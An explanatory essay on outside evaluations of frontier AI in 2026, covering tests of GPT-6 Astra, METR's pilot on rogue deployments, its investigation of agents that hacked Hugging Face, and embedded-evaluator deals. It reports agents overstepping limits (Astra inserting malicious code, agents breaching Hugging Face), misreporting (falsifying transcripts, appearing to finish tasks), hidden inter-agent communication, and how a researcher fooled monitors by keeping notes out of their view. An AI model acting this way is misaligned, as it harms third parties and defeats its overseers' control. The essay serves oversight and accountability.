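Apollo compared Astra's awareness of being tested with GPT-5.5's because it had no access to the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol. If it also lacked that access in June, its earlier finding that Sol seldom mentioned being tested may mean little, because Apollo couldn't see the text where the model was most likely to mention it. METR and UK AISI could both read Sol's raw reasoning. Apollo's percentages also vary a lot between rounds. OpenAI's three cards give 22.1%, 43% and 27.7% for versions of GPT-5.5 alone.

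Gray Swan tested an Astra checkpoint with safeguards on, which is closer to what customers use. It tried to hijack the model with instructions hidden in material such as web pages and code. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular also tested Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, puts the model's success rate on the easiest real-world hacking challenges at 63%, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's July card had reported 11% for Sol, or 5 of 44, so one more solved challenge could explain the difference between the two Sol figures.

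### UK AISI's simulated attacks

UK AISI tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of its task. It gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra did, so nothing could reach a real system.

Astra sometimes tried to insert malicious code into software projects outside the challenge. According to OpenAI's card, it did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies. In separate tests, UK AISI found no sabotage of AI safety research.

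UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, having found that Astra carried out such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figures from early September work out to 12% for Astra, so the institute had probably changed its scenarios or how it counted.

The comparison is awkward for OpenAI, which says in both its safety overview and its system card that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". One of OpenAI's own tests supports this claim, since Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. Both results can be true, because a model may improve in situations its developer has thought of and get worse in others. UK AISI also warned that it had tested only a small range of bad behaviour. But a reader of OpenAI's documents would learn only that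 Astra had improved. The comparison may not have been ready at launch, but OpenAI's log of changes to the card, which runs to 29 September, has no entry for adding it.

According to The Next Web, UK AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, not the product that customers received. The institute often works this way. In a report on an incident during tests in July, UK AISI said it can disable developers' filters to measure what a model can really do, and that its test conditions don't reflect public release.

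OpenAI released Astra with further protections, including automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools. It also limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). So the 29.2% figure isn't an estimate of how often ordinary customers would see such an attack.

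The result still matters because it shows what Astra does when some of the other layers of protection are missing. OpenAI calls the model's own alignment its primary means of preventing misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, but nobody had requested the attack in UK AISI's simulation, so training the model to refuse harmful requests wouldn't necessarily help.

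A bigger doubt is whether Astra thought the targets were real. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in practice. But UK AISI pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions in real incidents. The institute was still testing how much this belief affected Astra when OpenAI published the card.

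### Are these cards California transparency reports?

California's SB 53 had been in force for almost four months when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't describe the cards as SB 53 transparency reports in the introductions to the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards or in the opening overview of the Astra card.

OpenAI probably wrote the cards with SB 53 in mind, though. The law requires a transparency report to include a way to contact the developer, the languages the model supports and any general restrictions on its use. A footnote near the start of the GPT-5.5 card covers all of these. Its line about getting help refers to GPT-5.4 Thinking, so OpenAI seems to have copied the footnote from an earlier card. The GPT-5.6 card has the same footnote with the correct model name.

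The law doesn't require a label. On evaluators, OpenAI's cards disclose far more than it demands, including SecureBio's dates and Apollo's three days.

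## METR's assessments inside developers in 2026: the four-company pilot and the Hugging Face investigation

Outside testing usually happens because a company is about to release a model, but METR carried out two assessments in 2026 for other reasons. One was a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering the AI agents those companies use in their own work. (An agent is a model that works through a long task with tools and little supervision.) The other was an investigation of a serious incident at OpenAI. METR published its own account of each assessment, including what access it had.

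### The four-company pilot

METR assessed the four companies in February and March 2026 and published the result, its first Frontier Risk Report, on 19 May. It examined whether agents inside an AI company might deliberately cause harm there, and whether the company could stop them. The main danger it considered was a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission.

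All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for its supporters. METR could read the models' chains of thought. It also received information that the companies don't publish, including how their staff use agents, how the companies monitor those agents, and incidents in which agents misbehaved. METR names Amazon as another partner in piloting these assessments, but the May report covers only these four companies.

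METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR assessed the agents' abilities partly through its own tests, including eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

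In assessing motive, METR gave little weight to staged tests of whether a model will misbehave. Apollo had learned little about Claude Opus 4.6 from tests of this kind. METR relied more on incidents, some public and some that the companies had reported to it privately. Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

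Many incidents happen during real work, when an agent has less reason to suspect it is being tested. However, METR could learn of private incidents only if a company had noticed them and chose to share them. A company with poor monitoring would have fewer incidents to report and might therefore look safer.

METR could check the monitoring directly at one company, Anthropic, where one of its researchers worked for some weeks with access to internal systems. Playing the part of an AI model, the researcher tried to defeat the software that monitors Anthropic's agents, and managed to disable or fool it with modest effort. METR still thought that current models would find this very hard. The researcher had brainstormed and kept notes where the monitors couldn't read them, but a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, and a monitor can read that. If the monitors had had access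 to the notes, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

This argument works only if the models' written reasoning is a fair guide to what they are doing, and METR relied partly on the companies to judge whether it is. The companies told METR that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. They also supplied information about the models' architecture, from which METR concluded that the models can't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. An outsider can partly test that conclusion by stopping a model from writing its reasoning and measuring how far its scores fall, and METR did this on four benchmarks. The claim about training is more like OpenAI's checklist answers on GPT-5, because METR's progress report lists the companies' statements as evidence without describing any check on them.

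### Control over evidence and control over conclusions

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had "no editorial control" over the public report, according to METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

A company that can withhold details from a report, but can't change its conclusions, can still affect how convincing the report is. Suppose METR has seen the settings of a company's monitor and concludes from them that the monitor would miss an agent copying itself to another machine. If the company keeps the settings out of the report, readers see a serious claim without its main support. A careful evaluator might also weaken a claim that it can't back up in public, and readers wouldn't know that it had.

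METR's headline findings cover all four companies together. It found that their monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Each company presumably learned from its private report how its monitoring rated, but the public can't tell from the headline findings which company had the weakest monitoring.

### Assessing a company instead of a model

METR believes that periodically assessing a company is a much more promising way to judge misalignment than assessing one model at release. It also says its breadth and depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects needed.

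METR's case for periodic assessment is strong. A misaligned agent could do harm inside a company well before launch, while working close to the company's code and computers. The quality of monitoring also depends on the company, so you may learn nothing about it from testing one model. An evaluator without a launch deadline can set a more sensible timetable than the six days METR had for o1-preview. It also matters less whether a checkpoint matches the final product, because the evaluator is studying whatever the company was using during the assessment period.

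The disadvantage is that the findings go out of date. The pilot looked at agents in February and March, but its findings became public in late May. Several OpenAI researchers later told METR that by May the company's agents were already setting up unauthorised ways to communicate.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of the breach a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

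OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. Evaluators who test models only before release might therefore never have examined it.

METR responded to the news by proposing that companies systematically log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do that work or at least review it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI then invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to its offices. Greenblatt joined under a contract with METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and,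 in unusual detail, their methods.

The two sides agreed on 29 July on seven questions, which are listed in Redwood Research's web edition of the report. Six resemble questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the cybersecurity test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This question is fair, though the answer could shift some of the blame away from the model.

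Under the agreement, the researchers were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also didn't study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI limited the period under review to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later compromise of its own infrastructure. Nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later.

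Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks this last omission was serious. He said the investigation covered only a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts", in a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. He argued that the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure probably matters more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. A former OpenAI safety researcher, writing in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, gave the company credit for starting the investigation and publishing its findings, but called the limits on its scope frustrating.

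### Two days became six

OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days. They ended up spending six days there over three visits.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 200 more on request | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5 and 6 August | The same set of about 285 | The set held only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
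| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 in total | The set held the vast majority of the relevant activity |

OpenAI had picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so the researchers needed a way to find out what was missing. On the second visit, they took a random sample of 100 messages from a large collection that the agents had sent to each other. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three of these agents. OpenAI later searched harder and found six, then repeated the exercise on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

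On 3 August the researchers had already sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for collecting more data, but said they could go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI took that option because assembling everything would have taken substantial extra time. On 12 August, five days after the researchers reported the gap in a revised draft, OpenAI told them it had collected a more complete set and invited them back. Their figure for how much was missing probably helped persuade OpenAI.

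On the third visit they repeated the check with another 100 messages. They traced 93 to a particular action in the transcripts and found a likely author for six more.

If the investigation had stopped after two days, as originally planned, the public report would have been much vaguer and missing important parts. The researchers discovered only on their third visit that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts, and they could piece together the order of events only then. Cotra told the New York Times that they learned on their last day at OpenAI about the complex way the agents organised themselves.

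### What the researchers couldn't check

The researchers could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices. They had no direct access to the company's infrastructure, so they had to ask for each dataset. They also couldn't question or run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The researchers checked the transcripts by comparing one set of OpenAI's data with another. This could show that the company hadn't left out many of the agents who wrote the messages, but not that the collection of messages was complete. OpenAI estimated that it included at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the relevant system. That fitted what the researchers had seen, but they didn't investigate the estimate carefully. OpenAI had copied the messages after agents gained administrator access to the system that held them. Wijk and colleagues thought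 it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages much, but couldn't rule it out.

The amount of material was a bigger problem. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that models process). Reading one transcript of three million tokens would take a person nearly four weeks of full-time work. The researchers had six days for about 1,300 transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

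Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, it didn't make clear that one agent's plainly malicious action was malicious. The researchers didn't catch Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They spot-checked its work where they could, though its analysis alone came to more than a thousand pages.

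I think this weakens the report more than OpenAI's redactions do. A second model from another company would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system process its confidential records.

OpenAI's technical report and METR's also may not independently confirm each other. Both came out on 26 August. OpenAI had seen the researchers' drafts and used their work in its own analysis, but the researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement didn't cover checking its claims.

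### Redaction summaries

OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. This was more open than one of the contract extracts OpenAI published in 2025, which treated the agreement's terms as confidential.

METR handles redactions partly by summarizing them publicly. After METR published its GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato of METR said in an online comment that it had removed details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about its interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of this affected the conclusions. Without such a summary, readers can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or an alarming finding.

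The Hugging Face report states on its first page that, apart from the redactions it explicitly notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This does not rule out that some of the noted redactions were important.

Most of the noted redactions protect OpenAI's intellectual property. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. That context might have helped explain the model's behavior.

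OpenAI redacted the researchers' reasons for revising one of their estimates, so outsiders can't check the change. The researchers first calculated that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the main message board, then said that this was too high and that the real figure was around 3 to 4%. All readers can learn from a redaction summary is that METR thinks such gaps are harmless. The lower figure may well be right, and the difference doesn't threaten the main findings.

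OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond confidentiality. In response, the researchers made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR had said that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report hadn't led it to soften any language, but it makes no such claim in the Hugging Face report. Some of the edits may have made the report fairer or easier to follow, but the public can't compare the drafts. Reuters reported that the question of who controls such reports came up again that autumn in talks about embedded evaluators.

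### The cost of losing access

Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They said this had affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from frontier companies' employees, but it still needs access, which a developer can withhold without breaking any contract. METR might reasonably decide to soften a report slightly now to get three more investigations later. An evaluator that did this every time would eventually be of little use to the public, even if none of its reports contained a false statement.

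The footnote doesn't identify the judgement calls, so readers can't work out how much difference they made. They probably affected emphasis more than fact. The published report contains many findings that embarrass OpenAI, and the researchers were open about the limits of their data. I trust its account of what the agents did more than its praise for OpenAI's cooperation, because a wish to be invited back would affect the praise most. But the praise had some basis, since OpenAI handed over the larger dataset when it could have held the researchers to the original two days.

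OpenAI said the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it learned to better support future investigations. METR has since begun investigating incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want investigators to be able to examine AI incidents without the developer's consent. They said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They proposed a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States and can compel companies to produce evidence. The new body could still bring in experts such as METR. Its researchers could have asked for all the transcripts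 on the first day, and OpenAI would have had to hand them over.

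## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI: the terms agreed in autumn 2026

Until a government creates a body with powers like those, outsiders can investigate only what a company agrees to show them. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to show much more by taking in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its staff, systems and records. By mid-November METR had a team at Anthropic on terms fairly close to that promise. OpenAI had signed four narrower agreements, and one of its new assessors said publicly that its access wasn't comparable to an employee's.

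### Two pledges and a one-page accord

In a 12 September 2026 essay calling for slower development of advanced models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. They should also have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", as Reuters later reported.

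Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day. He promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

"Employee-like" is a loose term, because an accountant and a safety researcher at the same company can open very different files. METR offered a clearer standard in October, saying that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). By that standard, an outsider studying deception should be able to see roughly what the company's own deception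 researchers see.

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The signatories didn't agree how the reviews should work, so a company could meet this commitment by choosing an auditor who reads its paperwork for a week without accessing a model.

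The next day METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident, risks from AI agents across the industry, and how to anticipate further incidents.

### Accenture's Faculty and the evaluators' letter

In September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Faculty will test Claude's safeguards and assess whether the models behave in line with human values. When Anthropic announced this, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report their findings.

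Accenture was already doing other business with Anthropic. The two companies run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Accenture could therefore lose money if Faculty reports a serious problem. For example, if the joint group were about to sell a bank a system built on Claude, and Faculty published a finding that Claude sometimes hides its mistakes, the bank might cancel the purchase. Faculty's staff could foresee that risk and keep quiet without anyone at Accenture telling them to.

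Anthropic also pays for Faculty's work. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Pooled funding would make an evaluator's fee less dependent on the company it criticises. But it wouldn't remove the problem with Accenture, which would keep its joint business with Anthropic whoever paid Faculty.

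A group of evaluators set out minimum conditions for such work in an open letter that September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. They want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to the companies, and be protected from retaliation. They also say an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture seems to fail that last condition, unless its joint group with Anthropic is too small to count as significant.

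Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report", which is true but doesn't answer the objection.

The condition about retaliation matters even for evaluators that take no money. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

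Governments may eventually make some of these choices for the companies. In September California's governor signed two bills, one creating a framework for "independent verification organizations" and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the policy nonprofit that proposed such organisations. He told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

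### Who approves the report

In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October, less than a month after the pledges. The companies feared that embedded staff could take trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one of Reuters' sources.

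The negotiators were also discussing two other protections. Company employees might watch the embedded teams at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company might have to stay away from the others while embedded there. Staff will probably tell an evaluator less if a colleague is watching. If the second rule had covered whole organisations, METR couldn't have later agreed to work at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

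Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while those evaluators learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company.

The right to approve has some justification, because a new evaluator is more likely to misread a log or mistake a software fault for misbehaviour, but a right to comment would be enough to catch such errors. A right to approve also lets Anthropic block a correct report. A new evaluator is in a weak position to resist, and readers have no earlier reports from it to help them judge whether it gave in.

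OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. This is less restrictive than the contract extract OpenAI published in 2025, which required written approval before publication.

Redaction can still remove important evidence. How a company rewards its models in training can be both a valuable secret and the best evidence of why a model learned to deceive. The two sides can write better rules for handling such material, but some of it will still be both secret and important as evidence.

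### Three dismissals at OpenAI

CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, saying it was still committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

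All three were safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, according to thezvi.

The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important about safety, and the company can truthfully say it fired them for breaking the rule. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, outsiders would need to know what the three employees shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI's policies clearly forbade it.

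Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He had just lost his job and was passing on what others had told him, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI's intentions. But evaluators need staff who are willing to talk, and the fear would silence them just as much if it were mistaken. OpenAI could reduce it by telling employees exactly what they may say to evaluators without asking permission.

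### METR's six people at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This is close to METR's own test of employee-like access, since the comparison is with staff who do similar work. Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

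METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed. This is a stronger position than METR had when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. Anthropic could then review and edit the public summary, though METR approved the final text.

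Press accounts differ on METR's access to model architecture. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture will "remain off limits". The shorter first version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists "certain model architecture details" among the things that Anthropic can redact, so METR may be able to see those details but not publish them.

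In its pilot at four companies that spring, METR had based its confidence in monitoring partly on what it learned about the models' architecture. A future model might do more of its thinking without writing it down. If METR can't examine that model's design, it will have to rely on Anthropic's description or on tests that detect hidden reasoning only indirectly.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access to Anthropic. The company is developing three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. The highest level adds access close to an employee's. SecureBio is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic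 says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights.

Anthropic also says that all its partnerships except the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. That presumably includes its partnership with Faculty, which Anthropic pays and whose parent company is Anthropic's business partner. If so, Faculty has less freedom to publish than METR, which takes no fee. Readers will have reason to treat a favourable report from Faculty with some caution until Anthropic gives up the right to approve it.

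Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. He expects the six-person team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and to leave some unread. Bank inspectors also work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR has only an agreement with Anthropic.

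Krell is right about the volume, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. But METR can't easily send more people, since it has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Placing six people at each of the five main Western developers would take up at least 30 of them. METR can hire, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but few people understand frontier models well enough to do this work.

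METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since the agreement, one on 20 October about misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on 5 November about the automation of AI research. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, so its new office may have contributed little to these reviews. The November review drew attention to how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models. According to NPR, the review prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI without people, and some calls for new regulation.

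### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, a month after Anthropic announced its agreements, OpenAI announced its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI described the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord.

| Assessor | Subject | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
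| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a narrower scope than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the most freedom within its subject. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for doing well on tasks, which can teach it to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR can sample checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run, read records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors flagged, and set its own priorities. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. The agreement gives METR no right to examine a model from a different run, even if that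 model were misbehaving.

The two organisations have also discussed a second assessment, of OpenAI's internal monitoring, but haven't agreed its scope. METR reported on 22 October that, in an earlier exercise, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour and had found several new vulnerabilities.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Its staff will help OpenAI monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and fix them. thezvi welcomes the help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. A consultant who helps to repair a model isn't well placed to tell the public whether the model is safe. thezvi also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The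 report suggests that Goodfire values being a separate company, but it would still be a mistake to count its work for OpenAI as an independent assessment.

### How Apollo's agreement works

Six people from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release.

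The team will assess four claims. The first is that OpenAI's training didn't encourage models to subvert the people and systems that control them. The others are that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during use inside the company, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the other three claims, setting out its methods, conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess.

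To test the first claim, Apollo can examine training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and records of changes that OpenAI made during training. This is much better evidence than Apollo had for Claude Opus 4.6, because a model may behave differently when it notices it is being tested, but that doesn't alter its training records. If OpenAI had rewarded a model for concealing an error, the log would contain those rewards even if the model behaved well in Apollo's tests.

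Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it agreed on with OpenAI. Within those limits, OpenAI can still withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it isn't technically feasible, but not simply because the information is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

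A similar rule covers publication. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because it dislikes a finding. This rule will be hard to enforce. If Apollo found a few lines of training code that rewarded a model for hiding its errors, for example, OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the code because it is confidential, while caring mainly that it is embarrassing. Apollo's main protection is its right to tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

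Conversations with staff come under stricter rules. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

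Several employees told METR that OpenAI's agents had been setting up unauthorised ways to communicate by May 2026. If employees told Apollo the same thing, Apollo could try to prove it by looking for the agents' messages in logs from May, and could publish what it found. If May fell outside the agreed period, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation, which OpenAI could refuse. Readers would then learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but probably not that its agents had been communicating secretly.

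The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and it is easier to hold a company to a formal statement than to a remark over lunch. The rule may make little difference for technical facts, because someone with access to the logs can often check them. It is most restrictive for facts that leave no such trace, such as a manager telling a team to stop looking into a problem before a launch. An evaluator often can't prove this without quoting the people who were there.

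Apollo and OpenAI have also done joint research on training models not to scheme and on how models' behaviour changes when they are aware of being tested. This experience should help Apollo use its four months efficiently, though it may sometimes have to judge methods it has already studied with OpenAI's staff.

### Transluce's six weeks

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task to earn the reward). Its team will work on site for six weeks from early December, without payment, though OpenAI is covering computing costs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details these terms.

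The team will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought. It will also see selected tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI approves the team's members and screens them for conflicts of interest and for problems with security or confidentiality. Some screening is hard to object to, since the EU Code also provides for background checks on people who might handle unreleased models.

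Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. So if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed dangerous behaviour in a model like the internal prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, it couldn't tell the public.

Readers won't see everything Transluce finds, but the Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted report. The committee oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board and is outside the company's management. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them.

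### Has OpenAI kept its pledge?

Critics say the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Her count is consistent with OpenAI's announcement, in which the company offers Apollo and Transluce "researchers who can provide context" but mentions none for METR. During the week he left, Balesni had seen evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why, since Altman had already made a public commitment. According to thezvi, all three dismissed researchers see the agreements as a retreat from that commitment.

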